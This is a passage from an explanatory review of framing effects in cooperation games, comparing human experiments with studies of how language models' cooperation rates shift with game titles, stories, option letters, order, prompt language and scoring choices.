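Dufwenberg and colleagues tested both motives with 255 people in Bonn. They called the task either "the experiment" or "the community experiment", and asked people either to give tokens to a project or to take tokens from it. After choosing, participants guessed what the other two members of their group had contributed and what those two had guessed, and earned €20 for each exact answer.

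People's beliefs about what others would contribute changed with the wording, averaging about 8 tokens in the neutral giving version and just over 4 in the community taking version. Across the four versions, the word "community" lowered contributions (p = 0.041) and second-order beliefs (p = 0.030), the opposite of the usual finding. Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that the word may bring different experiences to mind in different populations. Contributions rose with both first- and second-order beliefs in every version, as we would expect if either guilt or reciprocity motivated people.

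However, the strength of the link between expectations and contributions also depended on the wording. For each extra token they expected from others, people contributed 0.97 tokens more in the community giving version but only 0.37 more in the community taking version. If the wording had changed only expectations, these slopes should have been similar. The reported beliefs are also imperfect evidence that expectations caused the contributions, since participants reported them after choosing and may have assumed that others would act as they had.

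### Games with only one decision

In a dictator game, the dictator doesn't have to predict a partner's move. If a game's title makes people care more about others, dictators should give more under that title. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) ran three large dictator-game experiments in *Do people care about social context?* and found no effect of social framing in any of them. This counts against the idea that the title changes preferences. It also counts against an effect through guilt in these games, since a dictator can still feel guilty about giving less than the recipient expects.

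Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, compared the two games in one population in Cologne. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player had 100 units and could cooperate to any degree. Some could transfer units to the other player, who received double. Others could transfer units from the other player to themselves, and the experimenters doubled whatever they left. The instructions avoided the words "give" and "take".

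Among the 106 people who played the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was more than twice as high in the giving version (p < 0.001). Players of that version also expected more cooperation from others and thought that others expected more from them. Among 96 dictators, the version made no significant difference to transfers (p = 0.699) or to beliefs. This suggests that people respond to the wording mainly when they have to predict what someone else will do. But with 48 dictators per version, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect about twice as large as Flage's average, so the null result does not contradict that average.

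Other wordings do affect dictators. Goerg and colleagues describe an experiment by Capraro and Vanzo (2019) in which dictators chose whether they or the recipient would get 50 cents, with the other getting nothing. Dictators were more generous when the instructions were worded in terms of stealing or taking than in terms of giving or donating. *Mine, Ours or Yours?* (Bergh and Wichardt, 2018) found a large effect even with instructions that researchers already treated as standard. Students allocated an average of 52% to the recipient when the task seemed like dividing a sum, and 35% when it seemed like an act of generosity. Bergh and Wichardt (2022) also cite a study in which dictators gave more after reading one added sentence, "Note that your recipient relies on you."

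Predictions of the partner's move cannot explain these results. Words such as "steal" carry a moral judgement of the act, and the instructions in Bergh and Wichardt's experiment changed who seemed entitled to the money. Both could affect what dictators want, or what they think the recipient expects. The case that framing works by changing what players expect their partner to do is therefore stronger for a game's title than for words that describe the act or suggest who owns the money.

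### Measuring beliefs and preferences separately

Researchers can also keep the partner's choice, ask players for their beliefs, and check whether the frame still predicts contributions among people with similar beliefs. The answer can change, as it did in the leadership research. In their 2020 working paper, Cartwright and Drouvelis reported that the effect of the title disappeared once they controlled for first- and second-order beliefs, and concluded that frames work through beliefs. In their 2024 article, which covers two studies, they found that contributions depended strongly on both kinds of belief, but that framing effects remained after the same controls.

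The later result deserves more weight, but controlling for reported beliefs can mislead in both directions. If people report their beliefs imprecisely, the controls remove too little, and some of the effect of beliefs looks like an effect of preferences. If people base their reported beliefs on their own choices, the controls remove too much.

The Zürich experiment with four titles also measured preferences. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports that, after seeing the title, participants divided money between themselves and a stranger, and were about equally generous under all four. But their generosity in that task predicted contributions much better under "Community" than under "Wall Street". A title might therefore change how far people act on their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

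Part of this difference may come from expectations, because generous people may also expect more generosity from others. When Bernold and colleagues controlled for beliefs, each extra degree on their generosity scale was associated with contributions that were 0.09 points higher under "Community" and 0.04 points higher under "Wall Street". The standard errors, 0.05 and 0.08, are too large to show that the two figures differ.

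The repeated game provides better evidence that preferences matter. In the tenth round, people with generous scores contributed 66.9% of their points under "Community" and 28.5% under "Wall Street". In the first round, participants had expected almost the same contributions from others under both names (11.0 and 11.2 points). Bernold and colleagues suggest that the "Community" name encouraged generous people to act on preferences they already had. But by the tenth round, participants had also seen how others in their session behaved, and over the whole game they expected more from others under "Community" (11.9 points against 9.0). Early differences in behaviour could have changed expectations, which then changed behaviour further.

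### The same tests for a language model

Researchers could run most of these tests on a language model by changing a few sentences of the prompt. They could tell the model that the other player has already cooperated, then vary only the game's title. If the model's choice still changed, the reason could not be that it expected a different move from the other player. A dictator game under different titles would test the same thing, because the other player has no move to make. Researchers could also replace the partner with a computer that cooperates at a stated rate, much as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* used scripted partners.

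Mollerstrom mentions a suggestion by the economist Ernst Fehr to tell players how often others cooperated instead of asking them to guess. This would work especially well with a model, because an evaluator can repeat the question thousands of times with stated rates from 0% to 100% and find where the model switches to cooperation under each title. If titles work only by changing expectations and the model accepts the stated rate, it should switch at the same rate under both. In the threshold example, a switch at 67% under "Wall Street" and at 50% under "Community" would correspond to a rise in g from 2.5 to 3.

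Mollerstrom notes that asking human players for their beliefs before they choose can change the choice, and asking afterwards can change the reported belief. Asking the same model the two questions in separate conversations would also avoid this problem, because neither answer could affect the other.

A model may also cooperate more under the Community Game title because its training text includes accounts of those experiments and it has learned that people do so. Such a model might keep responding to the title after its partner had moved, which would look like a change in preferences. Evaluators could check for this by adding titles that no published experiment has used.

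## Language models given the same payoffs in different stories

The simplest way to test whether framing affects a language model is to keep the payoff table fixed, change the story around it and count how often the model cooperates. The first large experiments used models from 2023, and some of the effects were much larger than any in the human studies. Newer models have a different baseline, since most of them defect when they see only the payoffs and an instruction to earn points.

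### Business rivals and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 play the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt and the harmony game (in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does). They set each game in five situations, including a meeting between two chief executives and a conversation between friends who want a compromise, and ran every combination of model, game and situation 300 times.

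They published the results as charts. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read the rates for the executives and the friends off those charts and converted them to approximate counts. They ran no models, so their figures are estimates of the earlier results and add no evidence about newer models.

| Game | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends | LLaMA-2, business | LLaMA-2, friends |
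|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% | 32% | 0% | 99% | 3% | 91% |
| Chicken | 13% | 34% | 0% | 99% | 14% | 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% | 34% | 82% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Harmony game | 19% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 went from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. The robustness score R puts this on a scale from 0 to 1. With two actions, the normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence between cooperation rates p and q is

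H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice in bits, which is 0 for a certain choice and 1 for an even one. GPT-4's rates were 0 and 0.987. Their average is close to one half and has an entropy of about 1.000, while the two entropies average 0.051. The divergence is therefore 0.949, and R is about 0.05. For GPT-3.5, with rates of 0.087 and 0.323, the same calculation gives 0.732 − 0.667 = 0.065, and R is about 0.935. LLaMA-2 comes out at 0.32.

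R alone is a poor basis for choosing a reliable strategic agent. GPT-3.5 does best on R, but its choices were steady across stories partly because they responded so little to the payoffs. In the harmony game, cooperation is the better choice for selfish and generous players alike, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19% of the business meetings and 43% of the conversations between friends. In the business setting, GPT-4 always defected in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperated in the harmony game, as a player who wants points should. Among friends, however, it cooperated at least 99% of the time in all four games, so its choices barely changed with the payoffs.

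In their reanalysis, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues shrank every effect by 30% as a stress test, which gave an average robustness of 0.783 and an average rise in cooperation of 31 points among friends. Without the shrinkage, the averages are about 0.69 and 44 points.

Both stories used the same payoffs, but the friends are described as wanting a compromise, while the executives are not. Some of GPT-4's 99-point change may come from the model acting out the goal in its description.

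### Competitors, enemies and colluders

*Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) prints its instructions in full, so readers can check what each story added. Two copies of GPT-3.5 or of GPT-4 played a prisoner's dilemma and were told in advance that it would last ten rounds. In each round, one copy chose first and the other saw that choice before making its own. Option 1 (cooperation) gave the other player 20 cents, and option 2 (defection) gave the chooser 8 cents. Each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 8 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 28 cents and the other earned nothing.

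The neutral version described the model as "together with" another participant. In a second version, the two players had a joint enemy, whom they could deter by both choosing option 1. In a third, they competed in a market. Engel and colleagues ran 200 pairs for each model in each version. They compared the results with an experiment by Engel and Rand (2014), in which people played the game once with the same payoffs and frames.

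| Frame | GPT-3.5, ten-round average | GPT-4, ten-round average | People, single play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

GPT-4 was slightly more cooperative than GPT-3.5 in the neutral version but 35 points less cooperative in the competition version, so an evaluator who used only one version would miss the reversal. Engel and colleagues had not expected the models to differ in this way, because they assumed that both had learned from the same data.

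GPT-4 also seems far more sensitive to the competition frame than people are, with a fall in cooperation of 58 points against 17, although the first figure is a ten-round average and the second comes from a single decision. The researchers also estimated a range for each round, in steps of ten points. In the first round of the competition version, both models cooperated between 50% and 70% of the time, and people between 40% and 70%. GPT-4's rate then dropped and stayed low, while GPT-3.5's rose to between 70% and 90% by the third round. So most of the gap between the models appeared after the copies began reacting to each other. GPT-4 had started above 90% in the neutral version, so the frame alone lowered its first-round cooperation by at least 20 points.

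All 200 pairs also come from one model, so they are not equivalent to 200 pairs of people, and Engel and colleagues concede that a critic could treat the whole experiment as a single case. More runs give a more precise rate for one model and one text, but no information about how the same model would answer a second version of the market story.

The market story changed more than the names of the options. Its instructions said that two firms that both choose option 1 "successfully exploit customers" and share the monopoly profit. Cooperating therefore harms customers, whom the payoff table leaves out, as in the earlier example of two firms holding their prices. The instructions also differed in two smaller ways. The neutral instructions pointed out that both players are better off if both choose option 1, but the market instructions did not. The neutral and enemy versions ended by asking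 how many cents the model gives to the other player, which invites generosity, while the market version asked only which option it chooses.

Seven additional stories help to separate hostility from harm to customers. In one, two firms bid for a government contract, and cooperating means agreeing on a high price. In another, two countries have armies, and cooperating means that neither invades. Engel and colleagues classed both as conflicts, along with the market story, and found less cooperation in the three together than in the other versions. They reported the three as a group and the government contract separately. With 200 pairs per story, their regression coefficients imply these approximate rates:

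| Story | What cooperating means | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market competition | Sharing a monopoly profit | 77% | 41% |
| Government contract | Agreeing on a high price | 44% | 37% |
| Two armed countries | Not invading | 55% | 99% |

GPT-4 almost always chose peace in the story about armies, but often defected by refusing to fix prices. This fits a concern for customers better than a reaction to talk of conflict, which should have produced the most defection in the army story. A concern for customers explains GPT-3.5's choices much less well, since it went along with the monopoly in 77% of its decisions and kept the peace in only 55%.

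### A human partner

Engel and colleagues then replaced one of the copies with a person. In August 2023, they tested 304 pairs across the same three versions at a laboratory in Cologne. GPT-4 moved first in each round and a paid participant moved second. The instructions told each player what kind of partner it had.

The competition version had cut GPT-4's cooperation by 58 points when it played a copy of itself, but now made no detectable difference. The joint-enemy version had also lowered cooperation between copies, but now raised GPT-4's cooperation by about 16 points. The participants' choices did not differ significantly between the versions.

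Cooperation was also lower overall. Between 32% and 44% of participants defected in the first round, depending on the version, and GPT-4 retaliated. In the neutral version, participants who began by defecting earned an average payoff of 102, compared with 169 for those who began by cooperating.

Engel and colleagues suggest that knowing it faces a different kind of player is itself a powerful frame for the model, one that outweighs the finer details of the story. That may be right, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Against people, GPT-4 always moved first and met much more defection, so its later choices reflect what its partners did as well as what it had read. Either way, an evaluator who measures a framing effect between copies of a model cannot assume that the same effect, or even one in the same direction, will appear when the model deals with people.

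### Thousands of generated stories

A handful of stories may be unrepresentative, so *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used a model to write many more. The stories varied in topic (ten kinds, from sport to fifth-century politics), the relationship between the players (allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances) and setting (the real world or an imaginary one). Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 different stories for each of the 60 combinations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama itself then chose an action in each story, and were told to consider only the situation described and ignore any future dealings.

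GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44% of the time. Llama's rates were 54% and 40%. The topic mattered even more for some models, including Llama, which cooperated in 75% of the stories about global politics in the twenty-first century but in only 26% of those about sport. Averages over many stories can hide large framing effects that cancel out. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both real and imaginary worlds, but among allies in fifth-century politics its rate fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one, so an imaginary setting must have raised its rate in other stories.

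The variation was systematic. A simple statistical model using only the topic, relationship, setting and order of the options predicted between 70% and 74% of the choices correctly. The variation also did not depend on the models failing to recognise the game. Their written justifications mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma in 16.5% to 70.5% of cases, depending on the model, and Robinson and Burden found that choices in those cases varied about as much across contexts.

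How many of these stories were really prisoner's dilemmas is harder to establish. Llama worked from a table with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but Robinson and Burden told it to leave the numbers out, so the other models mostly had to infer the payoffs from phrases such as "a moderate level of success". At least two of the published examples do not match the table:

- In a story about the Eastern Roman and Sassanid empires, both countries get "moderate growth" if both build up their armies and also if both invest in their economies. Mutual cooperation therefore gains them nothing.
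- In a story about the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden, the model plays the New Zealander and never learns what she gets if she defects while her colleague cooperates. That is the temptation payoff, without which there is no dilemma.

Errors like these would tend to average out in the comparison between allies and enemies, which uses thousands of stories, unless Llama made them more often for one group. They are a bigger problem for comparisons between topics, because a story about tennis and one about climate policy may also differ in their implied payoffs. The experiment shows convincingly that context changes what these models do, but it gives a much weaker estimate of how much wording changes their behaviour when the incentives stay the same.

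Robinson and Burden also tested a wider set of models. They noticed that, within the Llama and Qwen families, models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge tended to defect more, but they treated this result as preliminary.

### Defection as the starting point

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues also found that all six models in their CoopEval benchmark defected in one-shot dilemmas, whether large or small and whether or not they reasoned at length before answering.

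*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) also found that eight of the nine models it tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected essentially every time in a plain prisoner's dilemma. The ninth, GPT-4o, was the oldest model tested and sometimes cooperated. Each result comes from only ten runs, and a model that defects in all ten could still have a cooperation rate of up to about a quarter. But the agreement among eight models makes a high rate of cooperation very unlikely.

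The experiments differ too much to show that models went from 99.5% cooperation in 2023 to none in 2026. GPT-4 played ten rounds with a copy of itself, had to answer without explanation and had no stated goal. The newer models played once, reasoned before they answered and were told to maximise their points. Engel and colleagues had considered giving such an instruction but decided against it, because they wanted to see how a model behaves without being given a goal.

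The instruction may account for some of the newer models' defection, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, an older model, received the same prompt and did not defect consistently.

A cooperation rate of zero also limits what a framing test can find. The word "competition" cannot lower it any further, and a study that tried only hostile stories on these models would find them perfectly robust to framing. Tewolde and colleagues did not vary the story, so their result shows how the models treat a bare payoff table but not how they would play in a story about friends. They did vary the structure of the game, and cooperation rose considerably when the players could sign binding contracts or hand their decisions to a mediator. This suggests that the models were responding to incentives and had not merely learned to defect in anything that looked like a social dilemma.

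### Wording that still moves newer models

Kundu and colleagues tried to raise cooperation from zero by telling each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X varied from 0 to 100. Each agent received 3 for defecting while the other cooperated, 2 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, and 0 for cooperating while the other defected.

Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o's choices hardly followed the score.

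This is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because the score adds information. Suppose that the other agent makes the same choice as the model with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with some probability p. Cooperating is then worth

2s + 2p(1 − s)

and defecting is worth

s + (1 + 2p)(1 − s)

The first is larger when s is above one half, whatever the value of p. The models often reasoned roughly this way when explaining their choices. Whether a player should reason this way against its replica is an old dispute, but a model that does so is consistent if it switches from defection to cooperation in response to new evidence. The switch also moved with the incentives, as a good measure should. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other cooperated, the threshold in this calculation dropped from 50% to 20%, and three of the five models they retested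 began cooperating at much lower scores.

Another test in the same study isolates the effect of wording much better. It replaces "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reverses the scale, so an agent described as 80% similar becomes 20% different. The payoffs and the information stay the same.

| Model | Effect of describing differences instead of similarities |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Almost none |
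| GPT-5.4 mini | Almost none (it defected either way) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Slightly less cooperation |
| Gemma 4 31B | No cooperation unless the difference was 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No cooperation at any level |

The models in the first two rows would earn similar robustness scores, although Gemini followed the information under every wording and GPT-5.4 mini always ignored it. The same problem arose with GPT-3.5 in the older data. Gemma's result is the most informative, because it had cooperated fully at high similarity and seemed to weigh the score sensibly, but no longer did so after a one-word change.

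Some models also responded to the mere mention of similarity. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated in some runs when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In another condition, the score supposedly measured how well the two agents' results matched on random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when this score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted it, although at 100% DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Kundu and colleagues compare cooperating on this basis to superstition. That comparison may be too harsh for a score of 100%, because if the agents produced the sequences themselves, a complete match would be good evidence that they were the same system. Cooperation is hard to defend at 80%, a score that Kundu and colleagues describe as potentially no more than a persuasive label.

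Wording also has large effects in a quite different game. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked models from eight families to vote on their own survival. Voters who choose A always survive, while those who choose B survive only if at least half of the voters choose B. One version of the question began with the guarantee that A is safe. The other began with the danger of choosing B, followed by the fact that everyone survives if most people choose B.

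| Model family | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7% | 97% |
| Llama | 11% | 100% |
| Qwen | 6% | 78% |
| Gemini | 0% | 67% |
| GPT | 2% | 67% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 60% |
| GLM | 16% | 62% |
| Grok | 35% | 53% |

The two versions are nearly equivalent. The second does not cover an exact tie, which hardly matters in a large vote, and it omits the first version's statement that every living human has to choose. It also does not state directly that A is safe, so a model has to infer this from the fact that only those who choose B can die. These models had little room to do so because they had to answer with a single letter.

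Wang and Zhang treat a vote for B as cooperative and a vote for A as self-interested. But everyone survives if everyone chooses A, and choosing A is never worse for the voter. Choosing B helps only if other people also choose it and need the votes. This makes the game closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. The second wording may have worked by suggesting that others would choose B, much as a game's title can change what human players expect of each other.

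The figures are also rough, because each model answered each version only five times, at a setting that keeps its answers similar, and Wang and Zhang then added up the answers within each family. Older and newer models therefore count equally, and we cannot tell from the family totals whether the effect has weakened over time. Still, seven of the eight families moved by at least 47 points in the same direction, which is too consistent to be explained by small samples. None of these models was told to maximise a score, so their answers depended on what they took the question to be about, which the wording strongly influenced.

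## Option letters, order, language and scoring errors

The letter that stands for an action, the order of the options and the language of the prompt can all change a cooperation rate, and so can the software that turns a model's reply into a move. A story can give the model a reason to play differently, but the letters, order and language normally don't.

### A preference for the letter A

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play two-action games with random payoffs. The opponent chose A or B with fixed probabilities that the models had to infer from earlier rounds. The researchers read each model's estimate of these probabilities from its internal state, using a linear formula fitted on other games, and then worked out which action would earn more if the estimate was right.

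A model often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was called A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was called B. The extra probability stayed with A when the researchers listed B first, so the bias was towards the letter A rather than the first option listed.

The letters hardly affected the models' estimates, which were about as accurate when the researchers switched the labels or renamed the actions Z and Y. The bias seems to arise when the models turn their estimates into choices, and it shrank when the researchers stated the estimate in the prompt. These models had to answer with a single letter, so a model that can reason before it answers may be less biased.

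In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that prefers the letter A will cooperate more often if A means cooperate and less often if it means defect. This preference can also distort the measured effect of a story. Suppose that, without the preference, a model would cooperate 10% of the time in a competitive story and 50% of the time in a friendly one. The preference triples its odds of cooperating when cooperation is called A and cuts them to a third when it is called B.

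| Letter for cooperation | Competitive story | Friendly story | Apparent effect of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter preference | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| A | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| B | 4% | 25% | 21 points |

A model's bias toward one option letter affects its choices more when the options are otherwise about equally likely, so keeping the same letters in both stories does not remove the problem.

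### One model and 325 pairs of letters

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) deliberately made a model more or less cooperative by changing only the letters for its two actions. They were studying whether one agent can steer what another learns over many repeated games, and they wanted opponents that began with different habits. All of their agents started as the same small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

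They searched all 325 pairs of capital letters. For each pair, they recorded the model's probability of cooperating in five prompts, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They then picked the pairs with cooperation rates closest to 75%, 50% and 25%. The last column below is the unweighted average of the five published probabilities.

| Letters (cooperate / defect) | Target | Opening round | After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection | Average of five prompts |
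|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H / K | 75% | 60% | 89% | 68% | 75% |
| N / Y | 50% | 68% | 38% | 77% | 66% |
| I / X | 25% | 12% | 21% | 24% | 33% |

With identical payoffs, the same model cooperated in the first round 12% of the time when its options were labelled with one pair of letters and 68% of the time with another. The letters also changed how it responded to earlier rounds. With H and K, it cooperated more after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection, which looks like reciprocity, but with N and Y it cooperated half as often after mutual cooperation as after mutual defection.

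A study that uses one fixed pair of letters therefore measures the combined effect of the model and the letters, and more trials do not separate the two. With 1,000 opening moves per pair, the 95% margin of error would be 2 or 3 percentage points either way, while the gap between the pairs is 56 points.

Garcia Segura and colleagues chose these three letter pairs because they differed, so the size of this gap is not typical of all pairs. The model is also very small by current standards and had to reply with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. Larger models may vary less, but an evaluator can't know that without trying more than one pair.

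Option letters can also mislead researchers about the cause of a result. In one control experiment, two copies of the model learned to play chicken against each other, and one of them saw a running count of earlier outcomes. Both used S for swerve and G for going straight. The better-informed player averaged 2.60 points a round and its opponent 1.38, and 80% of the training runs settled on the outcome that favoured the better-informed player, so the extra information seemed to give it an advantage.

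The researchers then changed only the opponent's letters, to N and M. The better-informed player now averaged 1.00 and its opponent 3.00. The first pair of letters had made the opponent more likely to swerve at the start of training, and the second had made it more likely to go straight. Learning amplified that early difference. Without the second experiment, the researchers could easily have attributed the effect of the letters to the extra information.

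The order of the options also affected choices. When Garcia Segura and colleagues reversed the order of the actions and payoffs in the prompt, both players began by choosing the action now listed second about 99% of the time: cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, swerve in chicken and heads in matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Incentives cannot explain the result in that game, because one player loses every time both choose heads.

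This model seems to have favoured the last option, while the models in the study by Sobotka and colleagues favoured A wherever it appeared. An evaluator therefore cannot apply one model's correction to another.

### Randomised and fixed labels

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. It drew the option names for each trial from six pairs of letters: J and F, Q and X, R and H, Y and W, T and N, and P and M. It randomised the order of the options separately. The prompts followed earlier experiments on repeated games by Akata and colleagues, who also used neutral letters.

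Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A preference for one letter or position is unlikely to explain the 70-point gap, because no letter or position always represented cooperation.

However, the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano, played against one another and against scripted strategies, while the other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against scripted strategies. A model that returns cooperation will score higher against friendlier opponents, so the choice of opponents could explain part of the gap. It does not seem to be the main reason, because after an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

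Smaller differences between models are less reliable. Affonso ran only one trial per combination of game and opponent for each of the nine frontier models, and some models had as few as 56 trials in the cooperation games. That is about nine trials for each pair of letters, so one model could have got more favourable letters than another by chance. The four strongest Claude models scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, which is too close to tell which of them is most cooperative.

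When the option order is random, a model that always picks the first option will cooperate about 50% of the time, and so will a model that is undecided about cooperating. To tell them apart, evaluators have to look at the choices under each label and order as well as the average. The study did not run its planned cover stories at scale, so its rates come from abstract games and may not hold in a story about friends or rival firms.

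In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) always labelled the cooperative action A. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four repeated games, each with six stories, with and without a short message before each round. The combinations of game, story and message condition account for all 48 prompt templates, so no template swapped the roles of A and B.

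The table shows how often two of the models chose A. In the harmony game, A earns more whatever the other player does. Snowdrift has the same order of payoffs as chicken.

| Game | Qwen 2.5, no messages | Qwen 2.5, messages | Gemma 2, no messages | Gemma 2, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 44% | 91% | 72% | 82% |
| Snowdrift | 50% | 92% | 70% | 82% |
| Stag hunt | 48% | 92% | 91% | 92% |
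| Harmony game | 50% | 94% | 93% | 94% |

Gemma chose A more often in the stag hunt and the harmony game than in the prisoner's dilemma. The letters were the same in every game, so the payoffs must have affected its choices. But its 72% rate of choosing A in the prisoner's dilemma could reflect both a willingness to cooperate and a bias towards the letter A, and the design cannot separate them. The same uncertainty applies to Qwen's rise from 44% to 91% when the players could send messages.

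The main conclusion of Lorè and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem. They measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next, so an agent that always chooses A scores the same as one that always chooses B. They found that messages reduced the average from 63.8% to 18.9%.

### How the prompt presents earlier rounds

Without messages, Qwen's cooperation rates were close to 50% in all four games, but its choices were not random. In 91.5% of cases, a Qwen agent switched letters at all nine opportunities, playing A, B, A, B and so on, a pattern that the cooperation rate alone would not show. Granite 3.3 did the same in 83.2% of cases. Alternating makes no sense in the harmony game, where every B loses the agent points.

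A preference for one letter cannot explain alternation, because it would make an agent repeat that letter. Lorè and colleagues point out that an agent would alternate if it tended to avoid the letter it had just produced. To test this, researchers would have to change how the prompt presents earlier rounds, which this experiment did not do.

Robustness audits of social simulations, like the earlier one that found an effect of moral wording, can address this kind of problem. An audit can vary the instructions and also the format of the agents' personas and their memory of earlier rounds. For example, it can present the same history as a list of moves, a running total or a written summary. If cooperation changes with the format, researchers cannot attribute the result to the game or the persona alone.

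Even irrelevant text can influence an agent's next move. Lorè and colleagues took decisions from recorded games and recalculated each model's probabilities with different text placed just before the choice. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4 points, but presenting the same sentences as a message from the partner raised it by 8.2 points.

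Text about the colour of the sky could therefore match more than half of the immediate effect of a real message. For Falcon 3, the unrelated text had slightly more effect than the partner's message (4.8 points against 4.4). Studies of communication or framing need a comparison text like this, because adding a sentence changes the prompt even if the sentence is irrelevant to the game.

### The language of the prompt

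Models do not always play a game the same way after it is translated, even though the payoffs are unchanged. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Vietnamese versions of a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, three copies of a model each chose whether to contribute 10 units to a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided it equally, so a contribution of 10 returned between 3.7 and 9.7 units to the player who made it. The prompt described each player as either cooperative or selfish.

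With cooperative personas, cooperation rates differed by up to 29 percentage points between the two languages. GPT-4o had the largest gap and cooperated more in English. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a moderate gap, and Mistral Large had almost none. With selfish personas, all three models contributed at most about 2% of the time in either language, which left little room for a difference.

These estimates are rough. Each trajectory is an average over six to ten runs, depending on the model, with GPT-4o having the fewest. The three players in a run react to one another, so one early refusal to contribute can lower the whole group's rate. According to the paper's conclusion, English produced substantially more cooperation in all the models, but the reported rates for Mistral are virtually identical.

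Huynh and colleagues also used a classifier to match models' choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma to well-known strategies, and compared the results across five languages. The main text ranks Vietnamese second to Arabic for unconditional defection, but an appendix reports the most unconditional defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese. These findings contradict each other, though both passages include cultural explanations.

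The appendix also reports that the agent named first in the prompt mostly defected throughout. But in the main text, unconditional defection accounts for only 10.2% of that same agent's strategies for GPT-4o and 19.7% for Mistral. The order of players in a prompt may well matter, but these results do not establish that it does.

A difference between languages could have simpler causes than culture. The word for "cooperative" in the persona may be stronger or weaker in translation. A priming experiment had a similar problem when it was replicated in Argentina and needed new words with suitable associations. The model may also understand the rules less well in one language. Huynh and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their conditions, where Claude 3.5 Haiku played in Vietnamese with very small penalties and played as if the goal were to increase them.

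An evaluator can check for such misunderstandings by asking the model, in each language, what every player receives in each of the four outcomes. If it answers wrongly only in Vietnamese, its lower cooperation in that language is not evidence about Vietnamese norms. Correct answers would make a cultural explanation more plausible, although translation might still have changed the persona.

### When the software decides the move

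To calculate a cooperation rate, a program has to extract the action from each reply and classify it as cooperation or defection. The classification is easier to get wrong than it sounds. In the prisoner's dilemma that Huynh and colleagues used, both players receive 6 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A receives 0 and the other receives 10.

B gives a higher number than A whatever the other player does, so B is defection if these numbers are rewards and A is defection if they are penalties. The researchers scored A as defection and reported their results as penalties, which is consistent. But in describing the game, they call the numbers payoffs and rank them in the usual order for rewards. Someone who rebuilt the scoring from that description would report a 30% cooperation rate as 70%.

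Replies that contain no valid action cause a less visible error. Some programs record a default move when a reply is empty or unreadable. Let c be the cooperation rate among valid replies and e the share of invalid ones. If the program records every invalid reply as defection, the reported rate is

c(1 − e)

and if it records them as cooperation, the reported rate is

c(1 − e) + e

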